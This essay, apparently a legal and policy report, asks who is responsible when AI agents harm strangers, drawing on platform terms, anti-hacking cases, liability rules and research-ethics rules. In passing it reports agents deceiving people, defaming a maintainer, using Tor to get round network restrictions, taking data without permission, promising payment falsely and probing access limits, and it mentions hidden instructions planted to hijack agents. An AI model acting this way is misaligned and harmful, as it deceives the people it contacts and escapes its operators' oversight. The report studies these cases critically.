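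The worker and the researcher both helped the agent past an obstacle, but only the researcher knew what was going on. The worker asked the right question and got a false answer, so it would be unreasonable to blame them for helping the agent pass a test meant to stop machines. The worker was paid and received a five-star review, so the harm was small.

ARC Evals later stopped giving agents this kind of help. It also published the record, marking which words came from the model and which from the researcher. Without those markings, outsiders would still be dividing responsibility using an account that leaves out the researcher.

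### The nearest human as a crumple zone

Putting more responsibility on reviewers can also go too far. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with their press coverage, and found that blame can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of the person nearest to it. MIT Technology Review quotes her calling such a person a "liability sponge".

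An organisation could create a crumple zone by hiring someone to click "approve". If 27 agents, the number in the AI Village, each acted once a minute for eight hours, they would take 12,960 actions. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need 36 hours to check them all. If one of the agents defamed somebody, the reviewer would be on record as having approved the statement, although no reviewer could have read everything.

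Even a lighter workload can tire a reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people facing a stream of requests stop paying attention to what they approve. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Over time, people lose the skills needed to spot a mistake, because the machine does the work that kept those skills sharp.

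Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, while the tools they need to do it well hardly exist. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from older research on automation, but its conclusion fits the arithmetic. They want developers to build in pauses at important moments, and organisations to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. An experimenter who does none of this and sets a pace no one can follow should answer for what gets through. The reviewer is still responsible for a false accusation that she noticed and approved anyway.

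The Zurich researchers, by contrast, had a manageable amount to review and controlled the system that wrote it. The median comment was 226 words long, so even 15 comments a day came to about 3,400 words, or roughly a quarter of an hour's reading. The team had also designed the system, written its prompts and decided how often it would post. If a junior member reviewed the comments but had no say in the design, the lead researcher, whom the university warned, deserves more of the blame. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was the case, because the university would not name the researchers or even their department.

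Elish's concern fits the university better. The university's spokesperson said that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project. They were, but the university had set up a system in which an ethics committee could see the risks but could not enforce its advice. According to the moderators, the researchers also mentioned a provision that let groups apply before settling the details of each study. Only the university could change those rules, so blaming the researchers alone would have protected the system that let the experiment through.

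### People who pose as agents

The Zurich accounts were machines presented as people, but on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, people often posed as agents. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the site's exposed systems let people post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people bypassing the site's checks to post large amounts of spam, along with hidden instructions meant to take control of other agents.

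Li used the timing of posts to estimate how common human involvement was. Agents running on OpenClaw wake at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which makes its posts less regular. Li therefore measured the gaps between each account's posts and divided their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One whose gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also averages four hours, but its standard deviation is 6 hours, so it scores 1.5.

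Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li counts the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as showing human influence. The rest were unclear. Li used a 44-hour shutdown to check the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when the site came back, so accounts with an attentive person behind them should have returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 88% had irregular timing, far more than usual.

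These figures count accounts, not posts, so they do not mean that people wrote more than half of what appeared on Moltbook. Irregular timing suggests that someone stepped in, but it does not show who chose the words, and technical problems could also disturb an agent's schedule. But Li traced six of the site's most widely shared phenomena, such as agents founding a religion, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

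A person who meant to do harm can therefore hide behind the label "AI agent". *When Agents Talk* points out that even when an agent does the writing, its owner's configuration files set its beliefs, tone and topics. An operator who blames the agent should have to support that with records, since the person harmed usually has none. It makes sense to start by assuming that whoever controls an account answers for its posts, but the operator should be able to rebut this, because on a site as insecure as Moltbook was, a stranger could have posted in the agent's name.

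## What breaking a platform's rules settles, and what platforms owe

GitHub's *Terms of Service* allow only humans to open accounts. A person may also set up a "machine account" for automated tasks, but its owner remains "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions", even if several people direct it.

A rule like this one sets out what an account holder owes the platform. Whether the operator broke it doesn't settle an argument about an agent, because a stranger can have a good complaint either way.

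### Whom the terms bind

Terms of service are a contract between a platform and an account holder, who promises to follow the platform's rules in return for using the site. The person who receives a message from that account is not a party to the contract. Even Shambaugh, who uses GitHub himself, has a contract with GitHub but none with MJ Rathbun's operator. Courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract, but generally only if the parties made it for that outsider's benefit.

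GitHub's contract mainly protects GitHub. A user who has a dispute with another user releases the company from any claim connected with it, and a user whose conduct leads someone to sue GitHub must cover GitHub's costs. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid activity that "significantly harms other users", but GitHub keeps full discretion over whether to act. Shambaugh could report the operator, but the contract gave him no way to make GitHub do anything about the report.

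When an agent opens its own account, it is harder to say who is bound by the terms, because no person has accepted them. AISI's agent did this when it invented people to vouch for its code. GitHub's definition of a user includes anyone who "directs the use of the Account", but that definition cannot bind someone who never agreed to the contract. The operator might still be bound under California law, which governs GitHub's terms. Under the state's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person's software can form a contract for them even if nobody reviewed what it did. It is unclear whether the Act covers an account that the agent's operator never wanted.

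### How breach and harm come apart

An operator can wrong a stranger without breaking any platform's rules. Tenner, one of the agents that wrote to Schneier, had set up its own mail server, so it had no email provider's terms to break. If an agent on such a server falsely told a shop owner that her accountant had been getting her accounts wrong, the claim would be as damaging as one sent from Gmail.

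An operator can also break a platform's rules without wronging anyone outside the platform. GitHub allows each person or organisation one free account, plus one free machine account. Each of the AI Village's agents has a GitHub account, and the Village has had as many as 27 agents. If those accounts are free and Sage registered them all, Sage is far over the limit, but the extra accounts don't in themselves harm anyone outside GitHub.

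Reddit tightened its rules on automated accounts a year after the Zurich study ended, announcing the change on 25 March 2026 (PPC Land, *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*, 2026). Permitted automated accounts now carry the label "[App]", and unlabelled ones face restrictions or bans. If an account looks automated, Reddit may ask it "to confirm there's a person behind it", according to its chief executive, Steve Huffman, quoted in Social Media Today. Google's policies for Gmail, which the Village's agents use, have long forbidden spam and automation that misleads or defrauds people.

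The table applies these rules to the main cases, several of which happened before the current versions took effect.

| Experiment | Likely breach | Main harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI test | GitHub's bans on accounts registered by bots, fake identities and attacks; GitHub confirmed that some activity broke its terms | An attempt to deceive a maintainer into accepting malicious code |
| MJ Rathbun | Possibly GitHub's bans on harassment and libel; the account itself was allowed if a person opened it | An attack on Shambaugh's character |
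| AI Village's email to Rob Pike | GitHub's ban on using its data to send users unsolicited email | An unwanted message |
| AI Village's emails to charities | Possibly Gmail's ban on misleading automation | False claims about Heifer |
| Zurich study | The forum's bans on bots and undisclosed AI text; Reddit's ban on misleading impersonation | Members took invented experiences for real ones |

The two AI Village cases show that whether an agent broke a platform's rules is a poor measure of the harm it did. The agent that thanked Pike had found his address in a code change on GitHub, which makes its email the Village's clearest breach, even though the email was polite and apparently accurate. The false claims about Heifer were worse for the people who received them, but it is harder to say which rule those claims broke.

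A breach can still be useful evidence about blame. GitHub bans fake accounts because they deceive people, so an operator who has accepted its terms can hardly call that harm unforeseeable. The Zurich researchers knowingly broke a rule, so it is fair to ask them to justify it, but they have to answer the members' complaint as well as the platform's.

### What a platform can do about a breach

The simplest penalty is suspension. GitHub can suspend anyone "with or without cause, with or without notice". Suspension stops an account quickly, but it is a weak penalty for an operator who can open another one for free.

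A platform can also sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn brought this claim against hiQ, a company that copied data from its members' public profiles. A district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Such damages go to the platform, not to the people who dealt with the fake profiles.

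Treating a breach of terms as a crime is much harder in the United States. The main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. It carries criminal penalties and lets some victims sue. If breaking a website's terms were enough to remove authorisation, someone who lied about their age on a dating site could be committing a crime.

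The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. In a footnote, it left open whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

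The year before, a federal district court in Washington had decided Sandvig v. Barr, in which academics wanted to create accounts for invented employers and job seekers to find out whether hiring sites discriminated. The sites' terms prohibited false information, and the academics feared prosecution. The judge concluded that breaking a public website's terms in this way would not violate the CFAA. His ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not stop the sites from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract.

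In the hiQ case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in 2022 that copying publicly available data was not access "without authorization" under the anti-hacking law. That ruling favored hiQ, but the company still lost on the contract claim.

### When the user is an agent

Amazon v. Perplexity was the first case about AI agents to reach the Ninth Circuit. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the shop. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

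In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she did not accept the customer's permission in place of Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the judges as calling Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person". The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges concluded that the customer had done so, not Perplexity. They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an AI browser. Amazon tried again and lost in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

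This reasoning helps model developers more than experimenters. A developer whose servers only send instructions back to the operator's machine is in roughly Perplexity's position. The experimenter, who set the agent a goal and connected it to the internet, is in the customer's position. If the agent is only a tool, the experimenter is the person using it, which is close to what Schneier and Sanders argue. An experimenter could still reply that the law requires intentional access and that they never meant the agent to go where it went.

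The ruling is also narrow. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs, and they said Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. The result might differ for an agent that runs on a company's own servers and contacts a site directly. In an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, the same court held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook without Facebook's authorisation.

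None of these cases protects an agent that breaks into a private system. OpenAI's agents stole data from Hugging Face, and anti-hacking laws are meant to cover that sort of conduct, whatever a website's terms allow.

### When breaking the rules is justified

The best case for breaking terms of service comes from research on discrimination. Suppose a job site shows its best-paid openings mainly to men. A woman using it cannot tell, because she sees only her own results. A researcher could create pairs of accounts that differ only in sex and compare what each is shown, but the site's terms forbid fake accounts. If the terms alone decided whether such research was acceptable, a company could ban the test most likely to expose its discrimination.

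Civil rights groups have long run similar tests offline by sending Black and white testers to ask about the same flats. In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue over being falsely told that nothing was available, although she had never intended to rent. The testers had also deceived the company's staff, but the burden fell on the business they were testing.

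The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented the academics in Sandvig. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported Perplexity's appeal in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). A narrow anti-hacking law helps both companies that build agents and researchers who test websites.

Platforms need to control who uses their sites so they can fend off attacks, as Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, points out. But he expects them to claim more control than they need, and adds that people who had to check their permission to visit every site could easily end up in legal trouble by accident. A ban should therefore count for more when it protects users than when it protects the company from scrutiny.

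The Zurich researchers offered a version of the audit defence. According to Retraction Watch, they told the moderators that the topic's importance made the study crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules". 404 Media reported that they also claimed to have honoured the spirit of the ban on bots. But they were studying how the forum's members responded to AI, not how Reddit treated its members. Volunteer moderators had made the rule to keep the forum human, and the members bore the burden when the researchers broke it.

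The moderators had helped more than a dozen research teams and did not object when OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. They were not hiding anything, but they would probably have refused the Zurich design. A company's refusal to let researchers test it for discrimination may be a reason to go ahead anyway, but if the people speaking for a study's intended subjects would refuse to let those subjects be deceived, that is a reason to change the study.

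The study resembled an audit in one respect, because it showed that Reddit's filters missed 13 of the accounts. That is useful to know about a company that promises its users human conversation. But researchers could have tested the filters with a few harmless comments, without any account posing as a rape survivor. The audit defence would be much stronger for that smaller study than for the one that took place.

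It helps the AI Village and AISI even less, because both wanted to know what AI models would do, and neither was investigating the charities, programmers or maintainer whose time its agents took. Their defence has to rest on public benefit. GitHub lets researchers use public, non-personal information if they publish their results openly, but this permission does not entitle their agents to contact the people who wrote that information.

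### Detecting agents and removing what they post

Platforms did not choose the agents' goals, so they are rarely the first party to blame. But they have some responsibility for limiting the damage, because they decide how easy it is to open an account and can often reach everyone an agent has contacted.

Detection is the hardest duty to carry out. Reddit's current check would probably not have stopped the Zurich accounts, because a person posted every comment. The "[App]" label works for experimenters willing to register, but not for those whose study depends on concealment. Stricter filters would catch more concealed accounts, but also more real people who write or post like machines.

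In July 2026, GitHub's network restrictions did not keep out an AI agent run by AISI, but they did help AISI detect its behaviour. According to AISI, the agent used Tor while trying to get round some of the restrictions, and that traffic set off AISI's alarm.

GitHub could also do more to identify the owners of machine accounts. It holds owners "ultimately responsible" but generally requires only a valid email address, not a real name. A better compromise would be to require a verified contact for machine accounts alone and release it only through a legal process. Demanding identification from everyone would endanger people with good reasons to be anonymous, such as dissidents and whistleblowers. Operators could evade the requirement by passing their agents off as people, but doing so would be evidence against them if they were caught.

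Removing a harmful account is comparatively easy once the platform knows about it. According to Lowenstein Sandler, GitHub suspended the account the agent had created after AISI reported the July attack. The accounts listed by the moderators in the Zurich case were also suspended. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study morally and legally wrong and said Reddit was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Such demands can deter other universities, but they enforce Reddit's rights and do nothing to help a member who confided in an invented trauma counsellor.

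### Telling people and keeping the evidence

Notifying the people affected helps them more than suspending an account. Someone who does not know a message was false may keep relying on it long after the account is gone. GitHub gave the best response of any platform in these cases by helping AISI notify users after the July attack.

In the Zurich case, members learned about the experiment from the moderators' public post. Anyone who missed it could easily have gone on believing that a real person had changed their mind. A platform can fix this by directly messaging each person who received a reply from one of the accounts, with a link to what that account posted.

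Removal can also destroy evidence. 404 Media saved as many of the Zurich comments as it could before they disappeared from Reddit. Without those copies and the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed, outsiders would have to rely on the researchers' account of what they posted.

GitHub's terms leave injured people a limited time to act. When an account closes, GitHub generally deletes the profile and the account's own projects within 90 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. It does not delete contributions to other people's projects. If MJ Rathbun's operator closed the account, the comments on matplotlib should survive, but other records that might help identify the operator could disappear.

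A platform should keep a private copy of content before removing it, and publish a short account of any serious incident. The account should give the dates, the number of people contacted and what the platform did, but leave out the victims' details. Publishing a full archive of the attack on Shambaugh, for example, would spread the accusations further. Platforms that receive thousands of complaints a day cannot do this for every spam message, but they can when an experimenter admits to an incident or an investigation confirms one.

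### How far legal immunity reaches

American law requires very little of this. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what someone else posted. It also protects platforms that remove material in good faith. GitHub would therefore have a strong defence if someone sued it for hosting an agent's defamatory comment, or if the agent's operator sued it for removing the comment.

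The immunity can apply even after a platform learns about the harm. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), an anonymous user posted ads for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received many abusive calls, including death threats. He complained to America Online repeatedly and sued it for responding too slowly, but lost. Like Shambaugh, he could not find the person who had started it.

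Section 230 does not protect those who created the content, which includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating it. An operator who gave the agent its personality, its goal and a blog therefore has a weak claim to be a mere host, though the operator might argue that the information came from the model. A platform whose own AI system wrote the defamatory text would have similar trouble claiming protection.

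Section 230 also does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and a platform may have to keep a specific promise to help. In Barnes v. Yahoo (2009), a woman asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles that her former boyfriend had made of her. She said that an employee had promised to deal with them, but they stayed up. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim but not a claim based on that promise.

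The European Union makes immunity depend more on what the platform knows. Under its Digital Services Act, a hosting company is generally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of the content and does not act quickly. It must also give people a way to report such content. A clear complaint therefore gives a European host a legal reason to act that Zeran's complaints did not give America Online.

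England has a procedure for cases where the injured person cannot identify the author. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the person can send the website a notice of complaint, and the website can lose its defence if it does not follow the prescribed steps. It has to contact the author, and it has to remove the post if the author does not reply or refuses to give the website a name and address. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to either tell the host who they were or let the attack be taken down.

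## Whether research ethics rules protect the people an agent contacts

Platforms and courts usually act only after somebody complains, while an ethics review board can stop a study before it reaches anyone. But the board's job is to protect the people researchers study. An experimenter who lets an agent email strangers is usually studying the agent, so the strangers may not be protected.

### Who counts as a human subject

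Many US federal agencies share a set of regulations called the Common Rule, which requires an institutional review board (IRB), an ethics review board, to approve most research on "human subjects" before it starts. The US health department's (HHS) *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator doing research obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses or studies it. A person is also a subject if the investigator obtains, uses or studies private information that can identify them.

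Suppose a university researcher with a federal grant wants to know whether an agent stays truthful when it promotes a free benefits tool. The agent emails Maria, who runs a food bank, and falsely claims that another charity has endorsed the tool. Maria asks around about it for an hour, then replies that her food bank isn't interested.

The project is research, because it is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It probably also involves interaction, which under the rule includes "communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject", even if the researcher never wrote to Maria herself. She set up the agent to write to people, and a researcher who sends a questionnaire by automated email is still communicating with whoever gets it.

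She has also obtained information, because Maria's reply is in an inbox she controls. *FAQs from Applicants*, older guidance for people seeking federal health grants, treats receiving or accessing private information for research as obtaining it, and the same reading makes sense for an email.

A human subject is someone about whom the investigator obtains information. Maria's reply is about her food bank's decision, and the researcher studies only what the agent does with it. An IRB could reasonably conclude that Maria is not a human subject and that the study doesn't need review on her account, even though she received a false claim and lost an hour because of it. If the researcher were counting how many recipients believed the claim, Maria's belief would be data, so she would be a subject and the same email would need approval.

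The part of the definition on private information rarely helps, because agents mostly find people through public web pages.

The table applies the definition to people in the five main cases and the AI Village's Christmas emails, as if the Common Rule had bound every experimenter.

| Person | What the experimenter could learn about them | Human subject? |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the Zurich researchers' Reddit forum | Whether an argument changed their mind | Yes |
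| Rob Pike | Whether he appreciated a thank-you note | Arguably |
| Scott Shambaugh | How he reacted to an agent's code and its attack | Doubtful, because the operator may not have been doing research in the rule's sense |
| The Heifer employee who turned the agents down | The charity's decision | Probably not |
| The maintainer in the AISI test | Whether he accepted malicious code | Probably not, because AISI never meant to test him |
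| A Hugging Face employee whose systems OpenAI's agents entered | Nothing that OpenAI set out to learn | Probably not |

Pike has a better claim to protection under research ethics rules than one might expect, because Binksmith's rule that recipients had to confirm their appreciation required information about how each recipient felt. Sage could answer that it was studying whether agents could get that confirmation, not how programmers feel about being thanked.

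### What an IRB weighs

When a study does need approval, the IRB must find that the study's design keeps the risks to subjects low and that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. Researchers normally need each subject's informed consent. The IRB can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. To qualify for the waiver, a study that uses identifiable private information must also need it in identifiable form, and researchers must give subjects more information afterwards whenever appropriate.

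Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life. One polite, unwanted email probably qualifies, but malicious code or an attack on someone's character does not.

Short, harmless experiments on adults can be exempt from full review, but only if the participants agree beforehand. If the study involves deception, they must also have agreed to be misled, so an experimenter who deceives strangers can't use the exemption, however small the deception.

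All these tests concern risks to subjects, so the approval criteria do not require the IRB to consider Maria before it approves the study. Institutions must, however, promptly report unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others". If the study had needed IRB approval for some other reason, the IRB might hear about Maria after the agent had misled her.

### Whom the rule binds

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Many American universities apply its review requirements to all their research on people, whoever pays for it. A company or hobbyist using their own money generally has no duty to get such a review. Sage would have that duty only if a participating agency supported or regulated its work. AISI and the University of Zurich are outside the United States.

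The rule leaves stricter state laws in place. Maryland, for example, extends the federal requirements to all human-subjects research in the state, including privately funded work. That covers more experimenters but does not protect Maria, because Maryland uses the federal definition of a human subject.

In Canada, universities that receive money from the country's three main federal research funders must follow the Tri-Council Policy Statement in all their research, including projects those funders do not pay for. But the statement's definition of a participant is no wider. It covers people whose data or responses are relevant to answering the research question, and leaves out those who describe an organisation's policies as an ordinary part of their job. Maria would probably fall outside it. In Singapore, Nanyang Technological University's *What Is a Human Subject* uses the American definition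 almost word for word.

### People affected but not studied

Medical researchers have faced the same problem. Bioethicists use the term "research bystanders" for people who are not subjects of a study but whom it puts at risk. Some scientists wanted to infect volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. The volunteers could consent, but they might infect a partner who was or became pregnant, and Zika can cause severe brain damage in a fetus. In 2017 an ethics panel convened by American health agencies advised against such a trial for the time being, largely because of the risk to bystanders.

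Requiring consent from every bystander would make much useful research impossible, since nobody can list everyone a volunteer might meet. Ignoring bystanders would let researchers expose outsiders to risks they could not impose on their own subjects. A sensible middle course is to count the risks to bystanders in full when deciding whether to run a study, and to reduce those risks as far as possible, without requiring each bystander's consent.

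Computing has had similar guidance since *The Menlo Report* (2012), which a group led by David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally wrote with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It adapts the principles behind the Common Rule to research on computers and networks, and its guidelines cover any research that could harm people, whether or not they are its subjects. The group proposed asking whether a project has "human-harming potential" instead of only whether it involves human subjects, a test that would cover Maria.

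*The Menlo Report* asks researchers to list everyone the work might affect, including users and network owners, and weigh the harms and benefits for each group. It also asks researchers to plan for things to go wrong, for instance by preparing a list of people to notify. If researchers can't reach everyone affected, they may be able to reach a service provider that can.

One of its examples closely resembles the AISI test. A researcher runs live malicious software on his own equipment to see how criminals control it. Even behind several layers of protection, the software might escape and infect other computers. Dittrich, Kenneally and their colleagues would compare this risk with what computer users already face and weigh it against the value of understanding the software, rather than require him to stop. AISI could have used the same reasoning to justify giving its agents internet access,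 but it would have had to build the layers of protection first.

One drawback of comparing an email's risks with those of everyday life is that one more message always looks trivial next to the spam everyone already gets.

*The Menlo Report* also does not recommend a specific way to enforce its principles. When the Department of Homeland Security sought comments on a draft, EPIC (2012), an American privacy group, objected that the principles were non-binding and gave individuals few rights. It urged the department to follow existing privacy laws instead. The principles have mattered mainly because conferences can refuse to publish work that ignores them, as researchers at the University of Minnesota learned in 2021.

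### The "hypocrite commits"

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wanted to know whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the free operating system, through what they called "hypocrite commits". Each of these small changes would fix a minor problem while creating conditions for a worse one that was hard to see.

In August 2020 the researchers tested the idea on the volunteers and professionals who review changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The conference that later accepted their paper investigated the test, and IEEE S&P (2021) gives its findings. The researchers had sent five patches, or proposed changes, from two anonymous Gmail addresses. Three contained bugs, one was a valid fix, and one was unrelated to the study and sent by accident. The developers accepted the valid patch and none of the buggy ones, though not necessarily because they had noticed the bugs.

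Four reviewers rated the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly raised a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed up. Outsiders objected in November, after the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter. The conference chairs then told the researchers to consult their IRB, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research, so the chairs kept the paper.

The Common Rule's wording helps explain that decision. Lu and Wu could say that they were studying how Linux handles patches, but that process consists largely of people reading code, and whether a reviewer notices a planted bug is a fact about that reviewer. The conference committee remained divided on whether the maintainers were human subjects, and found that the researchers had given the IRB too little detail about the experiment.

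The dispute became public in April 2021, when the same group sent Linux a batch of poor patches in good faith as part of another project. A maintainer mistook them for a second experiment and banned the University of Minnesota from contributing. Its computer science department suspended the research the day it learned the details, according to the department's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021).

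Linux developers then reviewed the university's earlier contributions. According to a talk at Kernel Recipes (2025), a conference for kernel developers, 95 developers checked 435 changes. Three buggy patches had therefore led to far more work than it took to read them. Some of that work was the maintainers' choice, and one reader of the Linux news site LWN blamed the maintainer who had ordered the review for burdening his colleagues. But Lu and Wu could have foreseen the review, because a project whose code runs on so many machines can hardly trust the rest of a group's code once that group has sent bad code under false names.

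The maintainers' supporters disagreed about how serious the wrong was. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of the academics who had first complained to the conference argued that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm. Another reader thought this absurd, because anyone who posted a provocative comment to see the reaction would then need an ethics committee's approval. He pointed out that his employer sends staff fake phishing emails without asking each of them. A third replied that somebody senior at the company will have authorised those emails, which nobody with authority over the kernel had done for the patches.

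In *An open letter to the Linux community*, Lu (2021) apologised for not finding a way to consult the community and get permission. The researchers said they had feared that asking would put the maintainers on the lookout for the patches. That is a real difficulty, but they could have asked one or two senior maintainers to approve the test without telling the others. The conference committee suggested a controlled experiment on a simulated project, which it believed would have been at least as informative.

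The researchers withdrew the paper in late April, before the committee could vote on retracting it. They also disclosed which patches they had sent. The University of Minnesota promised ethics training for its staff. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), it apologised for the "extra work" it had caused. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* reports that Lu received counselling on his mistakes.

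The university still maintained that the study was not human-subjects research. Ted Ts'o, a kernel developer, suggested in LWN's comments that this was because admitting otherwise might have meant returning the National Science Foundation money that funded the work. He was angry with the university and guessing at its motives, but a university does have a financial reason to read the definition narrowly when it judges its own study after the fact.

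### The emails about privacy law

Jonker's lecture slides, *Ethics in CS research*, pair the Minnesota case with another failure from 2021. This suggests that the definition itself is a larger problem than Minnesota's late and incomplete application.

Researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites had put into practice two privacy laws, one Californian and one European, that let people find out what data an organisation holds about them. Their automated system emailed website owners under invented names and asked how they would handle a request for that information. The emails did not ask for anyone's data, but they read like messages from a real customer, and some ended by citing the legal deadline for a reply.

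Some recipients took this as a threat to sue. They included people who ran small or non-commercial sites, many of which the Californian law did not cover. The question took no effort to send by computer, but it frightened these people, who spent time working out whether they were in trouble. Some consulted lawyers, which could be expensive.

The researchers had described their methods to Princeton's IRB, which decided the study was not human-subjects research. The researchers were asking about websites' practices, and a person who answers on a website's behalf is in the same position as Maria.

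After complaints spread online in December 2021, Jonathan Mayer, the Princeton computer scientist who led the study, apologised and said that he had fallen short of his own standards. The team stopped the emails permanently, told recipients to disregard them and deleted the replies. Mayer also promised to write up the study as a case for teaching research ethics. This was a better remedy than the maintainers got, because it reached the people who were still worried, but it could not refund any legal fees they had paid.

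The researchers could have prevented most of the alarm by naming their universities in the first email. That would have made the study less realistic, because websites might then have answered more carefully than they would answer a customer. Removing the legal deadline would have reduced the realism less and spared the recipients the most frightening sentence.

This kind of mistake is easier to make with an AI agent. The Princeton and Radboud researchers wrote their templates and could have tested them on a few website owners first. An agent writes a new message each time, so researchers can't test the exact wording beforehand. It may also add a deadline because deadlines get replies, as the AI Village's agents did in their emails to charities.

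### When the agents run the study

In September 2025, a month before those emails, Sage gave its agents the goal of designing and running an experiment on people. The agents chose to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI. They first planned for 126 participants and 90 variations of the material, and one agent invented rooms and time slots for the experiment.

Tekofsky reports in *Research Robots* that Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted a screening form promising things the agents could not deliver. GPT-5 wrote a survey that falsely promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board, but never shared it with anyone. Staff saw that the plan would mislead participants about money, confidentiality and ethics approval, and sent three messages to stop it. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a summary by a Claude model that may contain errors,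 the agents then removed the promise of confidentiality and warned that answers would be public.

Thirty-nine people took part. The agents had planned to sort them into 18 groups using the last digit of their birth year. They asked for the digit but never sorted anyone, so everyone got the same survey and the results could not answer the study's question about trust in AI. The participants lost only a few minutes.

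Sage's staff were the investigators, because they set the goal, paid for the survey account and corrected the false promises. The agents chose the question, wrote the survey and recruited the participants, which would make a person at a university the investigator. But the Common Rule's investigator is a "professional or student", and the rule depends on someone who can give assurances to an IRB, report problems and lose funding, none of which an agent can meaningfully do. If GPT-5's survey had gone out, an unpaid participant could have complained only to Sage.

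The agents' study of the participants took place inside Sage's study of the agents. The rule applies most clearly to the 39 participants, who were plainly subjects of the inner study but needed the rule least because they had chosen to fill in a survey. AI Digest reports that an agent also emailed more than 25 professors to recruit people, with almost no success, and Tekofsky adds that most of the addresses were made up. Any professor who did get an email had agreed to nothing and was a bystander to both studies.

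The question of who the investigator is will come up more often. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes "AI scientists" that plan and run whole research projects with minimal human supervision. It calls for systems that track accountability and liability as work passes between people and agents. Before agents from several organisations begin work on a shared project, each organisation should name a person who answers for its part. Otherwise the research participants will have to work out afterwards who their investigator was.

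### What peer reviewers now ask

Because IRBs often decline to review computing studies, conferences have taken over some of the ethics review. After the Minnesota case, IEEE S&P announced a standing ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if an IRB had approved the study. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) trace the growing interest in ethics at security conferences to that case and to the earlier Encore study. Encore's researchers used ordinary people's web browsers to measure censorship, which may have put some users in repressive countries at risk.

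*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) shows what peer review can add to an experiment on agents. The Cornell team gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, then simulated a common error, such as a missing web page. In 65% of 2,000 runs, the agent took at least one seriously unsafe action. Some agents searched for private files or tried to get around access limits.

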